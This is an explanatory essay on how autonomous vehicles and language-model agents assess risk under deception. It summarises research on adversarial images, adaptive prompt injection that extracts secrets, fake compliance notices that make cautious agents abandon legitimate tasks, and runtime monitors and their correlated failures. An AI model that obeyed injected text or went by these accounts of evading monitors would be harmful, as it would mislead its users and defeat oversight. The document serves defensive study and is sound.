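It is hard to dispute that self-assessment depends on observations, but a system also has earlier knowledge and can choose what to observe next. Even when it can't tell two situations apart, it doesn't have to treat both as safe. For example, an operator who has lost two vehicles to the gang can program the rest to treat every calm puddle on that road as suspicious. The software still can't tell a fake puddle from a real one, but the vehicle can avoid both.

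Adversaries vary greatly in how much they control. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing agents that help with everyday tasks, distinguishes three levels of access. With interface-level access, an adversary can only send inputs through exposed channels, much as the gang can repaint the depth post. With state-level access, the adversary can change the agent's memory or the results that its tools return, such as the flood map. With control-level access, the adversary can rewrite the agent's governing instructions, and so can tell the software that deep water is harmless instead of faking the depth.

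The weakest premise is that a dangerous situation can be made to look safe. How hard that is depends on which evidence must be faked. Repainting a depth post takes a few minutes, but it takes far more work to make the same water register as shallow on a sonar, a weighted line and a street camera that the gang can't reach. If the deception costs more than the gang would earn from stripping a vehicle, the gang has no reason to attempt it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly observes that the defences against hostile text that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties the adversary cannot easily manipulate, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it.

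### A false depth reading

Suppose first that the weather alone decides how deep the water is, with the usual 0.5% probability of deep water, and the gang interferes only with the measurement. It makes deep water read as shallow with probability q. Looking takes 2 minutes, so the expected loss from looking first is

2 + 0.005 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 1,000] = 2.05 + 4.95q minutes.

Crossing blind has an expected loss of 5 minutes, so looking first is worse once q passes about 60%. Even if the gang falsifies every deep reading, the expected loss only rises to 7 minutes, 5 from crossing blind and 2 from looking. An adversary who corrupts only the measurement can't make deep water more common, even by making the measurement worthless.

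The gang does much more harm if it also chooses the place, blocking the drain on an evening when a delivery is due and falsifying the reading. The decision then depends on the probability a that tonight's flood is a trap, rather than on the 0.5% from past floods. If the sensor is otherwise exact, crossing after a "shallow" reading has an expected loss of 1,000a minutes, compared with 10 for the detour. The detour is therefore better once a exceeds 1%, however many harmless floods the operator has on record. If the vehicle has not yet spent 2 minutes on the reading, it should skip it and take the detour when a is above about 0.8%.

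The operator could try to estimate a from past thefts, but the gang reacts to what the vehicles do. If the vehicles stop crossing, traps are no longer profitable and thefts fall. If the operator then takes the months with few thefts as a sign of safety and lets the vehicles cross again, the traps become profitable again.

### False alarms and the price of caution

The rival courier's false alarms delay the delivery vehicle by only 10 minutes each, but a hundred of them add up to as much lost time as one stall, and the operator may attribute them all to bad weather.

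Making the vehicle more cautious protects it from the gang but helps the rival. Suppose shallow water is 10 cm deep, deep water is 50 cm deep, and the vehicle takes the detour if its sensor reads more than 30 cm. The gang has to lower the reading of deep water by 20 cm, and the rival has to raise the reading of shallow water by slightly more than 20 cm. If the operator lowers the threshold to 15 cm, the gang has to lower the reading by 35 cm, but the rival has to raise it by only slightly more than 5 cm. The two amounts always total about 40 cm, the difference between the real depths. To make both attacks harder, the operator needs a measurement that is more difficult to alter.

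An adversary can sometimes cause a false alarm without falsifying any observation. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched three planning programs from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware for situations in which ordinary objects make a vehicle needlessly cautious. They limited the attacker to objects that look harmless and obey traffic rules, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road. They found nine flaws. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could trigger an emergency stop.

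The software located the boxes in these scenarios correctly, but the planner judged an open road to be blocked, so better sensors would not have helped. Wan and colleagues think a software patch could fix one flaw, but they regard the other eight as hard to fix because smaller safety margins or bolder guesses about other road users could cause collisions. They suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slow vehicle needs less room. They demonstrated some of the flaws in simulation and with recorded sensor data from a real vehicle, but did not test commercial robotaxis, whose software is not public.

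Robotaxis have shown similar behaviour in service. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones even though they did not block the road. It called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to come. That incident was accidental, but in July 2023 the protest group Safe Street Rebel deliberately stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, but the protesters could exploit it knowing only that the cars would stop.

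### Attacks on confidence

To falsely reassure a system, an adversary has to hide a real danger from it. Research on image classifiers suggests that very small changes can be enough if the adversary can edit the image. An *adversarial example* is an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier labels differently. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting such images, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat every one. Five methods made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Six of the ten were also much less effective than previously believed against an attacker who did not account for the detector. A detector that catches inputs that are unusual by accident may therefore miss one designed to evade it.

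In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made small changes to images that left every predicted label unchanged but made the classifier less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. This harms any system that acts on its most confident predictions and abstains on the rest. The table gives the error rate among the predictions such a system would keep, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The attacker had no access to the classifier's internals.

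| Classifier | No attack | Largest changes tested |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, a single network | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| ResNet50, a single network | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, attack designed on other kinds of network | 6.4% | 29.1% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, attack designed on the same kind | 6.4% | 38.1% |

The attack did not change overall accuracy, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed it. The ensemble was more resilient than a single ResNet50, and larger ensembles were more resilient than smaller ones, but the attack still degraded them badly.

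The attacker needs to know or guess which predictions are correct, which Galil and El-Yaniv consider a weakness for large-scale attacks. It would not hinder the gang, which knows the water is deep because it blocked the drain. The experiment changed pixel values, whereas the gang would have to produce the effect with real objects on a real road, which is harder but may be possible. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, notes that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign.

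### Hostile text and language-model agents

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that a third party places in a web page, e-mail or report to manipulate the agent that reads it. An agent that could judge its situation well would recognise that a road report is not a legitimate source of orders.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) traces the contest between prompt injection attacks and defences. By mid-2025, fixed injections no longer succeeded against the leading models. Researchers then let the attacker adapt to the defender's responses, which raised the success rate against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90%. By autumn 2026, human-written injections from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

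Despite that low figure, even the most robust models Kurakin and colleagues tested were still vulnerable to a stronger automated attacker they built. All the models became easier to attack when the attacker was more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and the injections asked for random, mostly harmless actions. The results therefore measure whether a model follows injected instructions, not how often a deployed product would do damage.

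Fixed attacks made defences look better than they are in other comparisons too. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), on one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a defence that kept its error rates low under an adaptive attack. But its developers tested only one adaptive method, and many earlier defences also looked strong until someone tried a different attack.

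*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

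These experiments measure what models do, while a few others attack models' uncertainty estimates or observe them during an attack. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered questions and prompts, for example with typing errors and synonyms that kept the meaning. The changes cut the average confidence that models stated by up to 30% and often changed their answers too. Most of the defences they tried didn't help or made things worse. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, so the figures describe older models. The attacks were designed only to lower confidence, which suits an adversary who wants false alarms, so they are little evidence that someone could as easily make a model confident in a dangerous plan.

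Agents' self-assessment is weak even without an adversary. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

*The Value of Variance* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Several language models debated questions while an attacker used one of them to introduce plausible errors. On school mathematics problems, uncertainty was still 2.2 to 3.5 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones, depending on the measure. However, the attacker was trying to spoil the answers, not the uncertainty estimate. An adaptive adversary would target the estimate too, by trying to make the whole group agree on the wrong answer.

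### Warnings as weapons

Tang and colleagues found that agents often ignore danger, and an obvious remedy is to tell them to be careful. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested what happens when an adversary exploits that caution. Xiao took 51 pairs of tasks from AgentAbstain and placed a fake compliance notice in low-trust text that the agent would read. The business records were still in order, so the agent should have checked the claim where necessary and finished the task. The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent completed the task without the notice but failed with it.

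| Model | Stopped by a fake notice, ordinary prompt | Stopped by a fake notice, prompt that puts caution first | Completed without a notice, ordinary / cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% / 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% / 96% |

Gemini was the best at ignoring fake notices until the prompt told it to put caution first, and then it became the worst. An operator would have missed this in ordinary testing, because Gemini completed as many normal tasks with the cautious prompt as without it. Safety guidelines helped in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where every danger was real. Here, however, a similar instruction had the same effect as lowering the vehicle's threshold to 15 cm, and made the rival's work easier.

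Xiao also varied the wording of a legal hold on some documents, which the agent was supposed to obey. In seven tasks, DeepSeek always stopped when the hold was phrased as a warning and never when it was stated as plain facts. The other two models differed in the same direction, but with so few tasks the differences could be chance, and the effect did not appear consistently in a second set of tasks about publishing. If the effect is real, agents respond partly to alarming words instead of to the danger itself. That would help both kinds of adversary, since one could add such words to a safe situation and the other could leave them out of a dangerous one.

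### Evidence from several sources

As a remedy, Xiao told the agent how trustworthy each source was and had it check a warning against official records, or against the content the warning described, before stopping. Compared with the cautious prompt, this raised completion on 15 document tasks with fake notices from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and from 13% to 100% for Gemini. Part of this gain only undid the harm from the cautious prompt, since Gemini had completed all 15 tasks with the ordinary prompt.

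Forging the trustworthiness labels made little difference, apparently because agents could still consult the records. When Xiao altered the records as well, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of tasks. Stopping was correct given the altered records, and nothing else available to the agents would have revealed the forgery. The remedy therefore works as long as the adversary can't alter the records. The researcher supplied the labels in the experiment, but a deployed system would first need a way to authenticate them.

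A vehicle can cross-check its sensors in the same way. Suppose the probability of a trap is 2% and the depth post reads "shallow". Crossing now has an expected loss of 20 minutes, so the vehicle should take the 10-minute detour. But suppose a second measurement takes 3 minutes and the gang can falsify it in only one trap out of ten. If the vehicle crosses only when this measurement also indicates shallow water, the expected loss is

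3 + 0.02 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10) = 5.2 minutes.

The second measurement nearly halves the loss compared with the detour. But if the gang can always falsify both measurements together, a vehicle that trusts them has an expected loss of 23 minutes, and the extra check has made things worse. The two sources have to remain independent under attack. Someone can build an object that deceives both a camera and a lidar, even if the two may make unrelated errors on ordinary evenings. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao et al., 2021) demonstrated such objects.

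The operator also has to decide what the vehicle does when its measurements disagree. If it takes the detour whenever either measurement indicates deep water, the gang has to falsify both, but the rival needs to falsify only one. With three measurements and a majority vote, each adversary has to falsify two, but this requires another sensor and perhaps more waiting.

### Conformal prediction with a safety margin

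Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when an adversary alters the new observation, but engineers can restore it if the alteration has a known limit. Let t be the ordinary threshold, the highest score at which an outcome still enters the prediction set. If the alteration changes any outcome's score by at most M, the robust procedure includes every outcome with a score of up to t + M.

The proof takes one step. With probability at least 1 − α, the true outcome Y has a score of at most t on the original observation. Its score on the altered observation is then at most t + M, so the robust set still contains Y.

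For example, let the score be 1 minus the classifier's probability, and let t be 0.97. The ordinary set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 3%. If the adversary can shift any probability by up to two percentage points, the robust set must include every outcome with at least 1%. Suppose the classifier would give deep water 3.5%, but the gang lowers this to 1.5%. The ordinary set then excludes "deep", while the robust set still includes it.

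Finding M is the difficult part because a neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change to the image. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler and colleagues, 2022) averages the network's scores over many copies of the image with random noise, so that the result changes more gradually. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) pointed out that this guarantee did not fully hold in practice, because software can average only a limited number of copies, and corrected the problem. It also noted that the original method tended to produce large prediction sets.

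Large sets help the rival, because they make the vehicle stop to ask or take the detour more often. The bound also covers only small changes to the image, so a gang that replaces the depth post or stages the whole scene isn't limited to two percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the occasion either, because the gang can try to arrange the kind of flood that the procedure misses.

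### Planning against an opponent

A vehicle that follows the worst-case rule doesn't need to estimate how often traps occur, because it always takes the detour. This protects it from the gang, but the rival gets the delay it wants every time without doing anything.

A *game-theoretic* planner assumes that the adversary also compares gains and costs. Suppose setting a trap costs the gang $300 in work and risk, and a stranded vehicle brings in $1,000. If the vehicle crosses after every "shallow" reading, each trap earns $700. If it never crosses, the gang stops setting traps and the vehicle loses 10 minutes unnecessarily. The vehicle can do better than with either policy by crossing at random, with a fixed probability x. A trap then earns $1,000x − $300 on average, which is a loss when x is below 30%. If the gang knows that x is 29%, traps are no longer worthwhile, and the vehicle's average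 loss after a "shallow" reading falls from 10 minutes to 7.1.

The choice has to be truly random, because a gang that could predict the crossings would set traps only on those evenings. The operator also has to keep to the rule after the traps stop, even though crossing every evening will then look better, because the gang will set traps again as soon as it notices the change.

The plan depends heavily on what the operator believes about the gang. If a stripped vehicle brings in $2,000, a trap earns $280 on average even when x is 29%, so the gang sets one every evening. The vehicle's expected loss rises to about 297 minutes, nearly thirty times the loss from the detour. A vandal who doesn't care about money would have the same effect. The operator no longer has to estimate the chance of a trap but now has to estimate the gang's finances and motives, and a mistake could lead to a very large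 loss.

Randomising the check is less risky. If the vehicle can measure the depth in two ways and the gang can falsify only one on any evening, choosing between them at random exposes half of the traps. The detour then becomes the better plan only when the probability of a trap exceeds about 2%, instead of 1%. Airport police in Los Angeles have used software based on similar reasoning to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols, as Pita and colleagues (2008) describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Such a system is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the attacks it deterred.

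### When an opponent is the normal case

Danks argues that military and security systems will almost certainly face attempts to deceive them, whereas a delivery company might hope that nobody will bother to deceive its vehicles. Adversarial examples rarely arise by chance and take careful work to construct, but an enemy has the time and ability to do it. Militaries also most want to use machines on ground that the enemy controls or contests, because it is the most dangerous for soldiers. The enemy has the most influence there over what the machines observe.

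Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the damage a system could do before someone corrects it depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure lasts. Scharre lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the causes of failure, and warns that the same failure could occur in many weapons of one type at once. In a delivery fleet, if one vehicle arrives every 10 minutes and the dispatcher notices the gang's trick after half an hour, the fleet loses about 3,000 minutes instead of 1,000.

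To limit the damage, Scharre favours having a person approve each attack wherever possible. Danks also recommends involving people, because the tricks that fool image classifiers seldom fool humans. But he notes that surveillance systems collect more data than people can examine, and that some sensors may pass on only what they classify as unusual, without keeping the original image. A person is also little help against ordinary deception, since a dispatcher who sees a repainted depth post through the vehicle's camera will misread the depth too.

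Sometimes the system cannot ask anyone for help. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a design for software that would defend a computer, such as one in a self-driving car, after hostile software has got in. Kott assumes that the intruder has cut the connection to the remote operators or is imitating it, so the adversary could answer a request for help. The agent must decide by itself, weighing the harm its countermeasures could do to the computer against the harm of leaving the intruder alone.

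Kott's agent would reason about the intruder's likely next actions and use concealment and deception to avoid detection. Concealment makes an adaptive attack harder, since an intruder who can't study the agent's assessment can't easily design observations to fool it. But messages to friendly agents could reveal its location, so it may have to do without cross-checks from those agents. When there is no time to plan, it falls back on simple rules that link a condition to an action, which an intruder who learns them can trigger deliberately. In exceptional cases the agent may enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself to avoid doing harm, and an adversary who wants the computer left undefended would try to provoke this response.

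## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own judgement

If the software that estimates the depth also decides whether to cross, the gang only has to corrupt that estimate. Safety engineers therefore give part of the decision to a *runtime monitor*, a component separate from the planner that checks behaviour during operation and can block or replace an action. At the underpass, the monitor could be as simple as a float switch under the bumper that applies the brakes when water lifts it, regardless of the planner's depth estimate.

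### Why engineers keep the monitor separate

Nobody can test a complex planner for long enough to show that it is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers in commercial aviation must show that strict safety limits hold despite any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence through flight testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years, and the testing would have to start again after each software update.

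A monitor can be much simpler than the planner because it does not handle delivery times or fuel. Making the planner more complex does not make it harder to prove that the monitor works, and the proof remains valid when engineers change the planner. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the planner itself and regard the monitor as an addition to it.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes it for a drone. A complex controller flies the drone in normal conditions. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to test exhaustively. A decision module compares the drone's state with a safety envelope and switches to the safety controller if it detects a violation. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture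 for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify only the decision module and the safety controller in advance. Simplex and related designs are known as *run time assurance*.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, every state that currently breaks no safety rule, from the *safe set*, the states from which the controller can keep to the rules indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

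Suppose the delivery vehicle is on the ramp at distance d from the water, moving at speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. If the rule is to stay out of the water, then

constraint set: d ≥ 0

safe set: d ≥ v² / 2a.

At 5 metres per second and a braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.2 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle can travel 2.5 metres before it starts to slow down. The monitor therefore has to intervene when the vehicle is 7.5 metres from the water. At 10 metres per second, it has to intervene at 25 metres.

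These distances depend on the assumed braking rate. If mud on the ramp halves that rate, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, and a monitor set to 7.5 metres lets it roll into the water. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real machine deviates significantly from its model. An engineer can assume the worst plausible braking rate instead, but the vehicle will then stop earlier than necessary on a dry road.

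Some monitors change the planner's command as little as possible instead of handing over control. On the ramp, such a monitor might reduce the speed from 10 to 5 metres per second and let the vehicle continue to a point nearer the water.

### A rescue in flight

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

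The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious. This single rescue in service shows a monitor acting in time when the main controller, here a person, was incapacitated. It doesn't show how often the system intervenes needlessly or fails to intervene. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning, so its success is evidence for simple monitors but not for learned ones.

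The same paper calls run time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers such as neural networks. It identifies the aircraft standard practice ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for this method.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a layered design in which an assurance module filters the commands of a neural network that flies an aircraft. A separate monitor hands control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft leaves preset limits, and the pilot can also take over at any time. The pilot and a test engineer can switch the assurance module off or change its settings, so a mistake by either could remove that layer.

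Before a machine enters service, Simplex normally requires a proof that the safety controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation, so the safety controller can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions within the aircraft model.

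A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has given it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check for collisions, road edges and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, but do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A collision monitor would let the delivery vehicle drive into calm, deep water because the water contains no obstacles.

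*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises discussions among safety engineers from several industries. The engineers warned that monitors might restrict a system too much, and they had no settled way to resolve disagreements between a monitor and a learned component. Always obeying the monitor is simple, but the system must then act on every false alarm.

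### Checking a software action before it takes effect

The dispatcher's language-model agent acts through commands and changes to files, so a separate program can inspect each one before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a program on commands typed into a computer's command line. The program makes three checks:

1. The command has valid syntax, according to the command line's own parser.
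2. The tool that the command calls exists on the computer.
3. Each option in the command appears in the tool's help text.

The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these commands, 1,986 were valid examples from a collection that people had written and checked. Althoubi made the other 7,944 invalid, dividing them equally among four kinds of error: missing tools, bad syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options.

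| Version | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and tool checks only | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, without a verdict on one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks made no mistakes because they test exactly the property that makes a command invalid. The full version refused 198 valid commands, all of which contained real options that the program had failed to extract from the help text. Althoubi suggests that the first two checks should block a command and the third should only issue a warning. The program takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

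The 50% figure depends on the make-up of the test set, because half of the invalid commands had the two kinds of error that the first two checks detect. A real agent may make different mistakes. Althoubi tried the program on only 42 commands and 9 file edits from a Claude model. All were valid, so this test could not measure how many real errors the program would catch.

How an agent specifies a file edit affects whether errors are detected. It can give line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", or quote the text it wants to replace. When Althoubi shifted the files by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of them without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text never corrupted a file without warning, because they failed visibly when the text did not match.

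Althoubi also built a guard that refuses an edit when the match is uncertain. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits on files that had changed since the agent read them. A more tolerant method completed 97.7% of these edits and silently put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. The guard therefore refuses about 21 edits for each silent error the tolerant method makes, so it is the better choice if a silent error is more than about 21 times as bad as a refusal. For comparison, a stall is 100 times as bad as a detour for the delivery vehicle.

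None of these checks shows whether a valid action is a good one. An order to send the vehicle through the underpass can be valid even when the water there is two metres deep. Althoubi also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unintentional, and recommends running actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, if the agent might try to evade the check.

### Staged actions and fixed permissions

*Staged execution* gives other checks time to work. The agent could draft the afternoon's routes, and before the vehicles receive them, a program could reject any draft that uses a closed road. A second language model, like the verifier that Tang and colleagues tested, could also check whether the routes make sense.

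Another option is to undo actions afterwards. Althoubi points out that this helps only if someone notices the error, which is unlikely when the failure is silent. The dispatcher can cancel a wrong route while the vehicle is still in the depot, but cannot undo a stall.

Permissions that the operator sets in advance limit the damage even if every assessment is wrong. In the earlier example of a deceived fleet, a vehicle arrived every 10 minutes, and the fleet lost about 3,000 minutes to the gang's trick before the dispatcher noticed it. If a fixed rule had kept a second vehicle out of the underpass until the first had reported from the far side, the first vehicle would have stalled and the next two would have taken the detour, for a loss of 1,020 minutes. The rule would also cause some unnecessary detours on harmless evenings.

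The program that enforces such permissions must not take instructions from the text the agent reads. Otherwise a hostile road report could change the permissions as well as the route.

### Warning of failure during a run

An agent can take a series of valid actions and still be heading for failure. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of completed runs to detect this. A small neural network with a memory of earlier steps reads each action and its result, and estimates the probability that the run will fail within a set number of further steps, or at any later point. Its only training labels are whether each past run succeeded, so nobody has to label individual steps.

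Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold using successful runs that they had kept out of training. They recorded the highest risk score in each run, then used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that about 90% of successful runs should stay below. The table gives the results for the version that predicts failure at any later point. The last column averages over all failed runs, counting a run without a warning as zero.

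| Test | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with a warning | Share of the run left at the first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62% |

The monitor warned of 56.1% to 93.0% of failures, depending on the test, averaged over all the prediction ranges tried. The timing of a warning matters as much as the number of failures covered. A simpler statistical method warned of every failure on three of the four tests, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it did.

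If failures are rare, most warnings will be false. Suppose a more reliable agent fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as on TerminalBench. It would catch 44 of the failures and raise about 104 false alarms. A dispatcher who has to investigate about 148 warnings to find 44 problems may start to ignore the warnings.

Every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs, and Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents. The limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the earlier ones.

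A run that completes its task can still break rules. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five written rules, one of which allows an agent to cancel only pending orders. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the test had counted as successes. A monitor that learns from final outcomes treats those 21 runs as good examples, so an operator who cares about the rules has to check for violations separately.

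### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check seems an obvious improvement, but its value depends on which dangers it catches. The share of dangerous cases that get past both a planner and a monitor is

P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the planner missed).

Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss 10% of dangerous floods. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses 10% of the floods that the planner missed, so 1% of dangerous floods get past both. If the monitor misses half of the floods that the planner missed, 5% get past both.

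Testing the monitor alone would not reveal the difference, because it catches 90% of dangerous floods in both cases. Engineers have to test it on the floods that the planner missed. This takes a lot of data, since the planner misses only about 100 in every 1,000 dangerous floods.

A planner and a monitor can make the same errors even if separate teams build them. Suppose 90% of dangerous floods occur in daylight, when each system misses 5%, and 10% occur at night, when glare makes each miss 55%. Each system then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within the day and within the night, both systems miss 3.25% of the floods, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

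Shared parts make this worse. If the planner and the monitor are copies of one language model, a report that misleads one will probably mislead the other. If they learned from the same labelled pictures, they will share errors such as the missed dip in the road. Shared sensors are a particular problem for Simplex. In the drone design described above, both controllers receive the same sensor data, so a false reading can mislead the trusted controller as easily as the complex one.

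*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for redundancy based on different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because identical copies share the same design faults. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that engineers should not claim diversity without proof that the components are dissimilar enough. They also leave open whether several unreliable learned components can be combined into a reliable system, as unreliable hardware components can.

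The float switch shares almost nothing with the camera, so glare and bad training labels do not affect it. But it reacts only once the vehicle is in the water, so an operator may have to choose between an early warning with the planner's weaknesses and an independent one that comes late.

The benefit of the second check must also outweigh its false alarms. Suppose 1,000 crossings include five deep floods, and the planner alone detects 90% of the floods with no false alarms. Adding an independent monitor that also catches 90% saves about 446 minutes, while adding one that misses half of what the planner misses saves about 248. Each shallow crossing the monitor stops adds 10 minutes, so the independent monitor is worthwhile only if it stops fewer than about 4.5% of shallow crossings, and the other only if it stops fewer than about 2.5%. These limits would be much higher if a stall endangered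 someone's life.

Even with independent errors, ten dangerous floods in 1,000 get past both checks, and the gang could learn to arrange floods like those ten.

### What standards and regulations require

Engineers usually present the evidence for their checks in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The documents below differ in what they require the developer to demonstrate and what they leave to guidance or judgement.

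| Document | What the developer has to demonstrate | What is recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), for road vehicles | Acceptably low risk from known hazardous scenarios and from those still unknown | Which methods to use, and how much risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | A safety case that covers the mandatory topics and has passed an independent assessment | Topics marked as recommended, and the choice of technology |
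| Draft UN Regulation No. 185, for automated driving systems | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service | Interpretation, in a separate guidance document |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), for autonomous weapons | That the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against adaptive adversaries | How to design the tests |

ISO 21448 treats deep water in an underpass as a known hazardous scenario once an engineer has listed it, and a collapsed road under the water as an unknown one until somebody thinks of it or a test vehicle finds it. The developer has to search for unknown scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is low, but the standard does not require the vehicle to estimate its own ignorance while it drives. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the standard gives no guidance on "how safe is safe enough" and is ambiguous about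 machine learning. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The UN regulation is not yet in force at the end of 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June. Countries that voted under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval supported it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by 30 January 2027.

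The forum also approved a parallel technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member then follows its own national process and may decide not to adopt the rules, so the vote alone did not change the law for robotaxis in San Francisco.

Both UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Officials were still revising the guidance document in September. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also combine performance tests with the manufacturer's evidence that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The quality of this evidence is very important because a manufacturer could present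 a monitor's 90% detection rate without having tested the monitor on cases the planner missed.

None of the four documents in the table requires a separate test of the system's self-assessment against an opponent. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves the methods to other standards. NHTSA's summary of the parallel UN regulation lists six groups of provisions, none specifically about deliberate deception.

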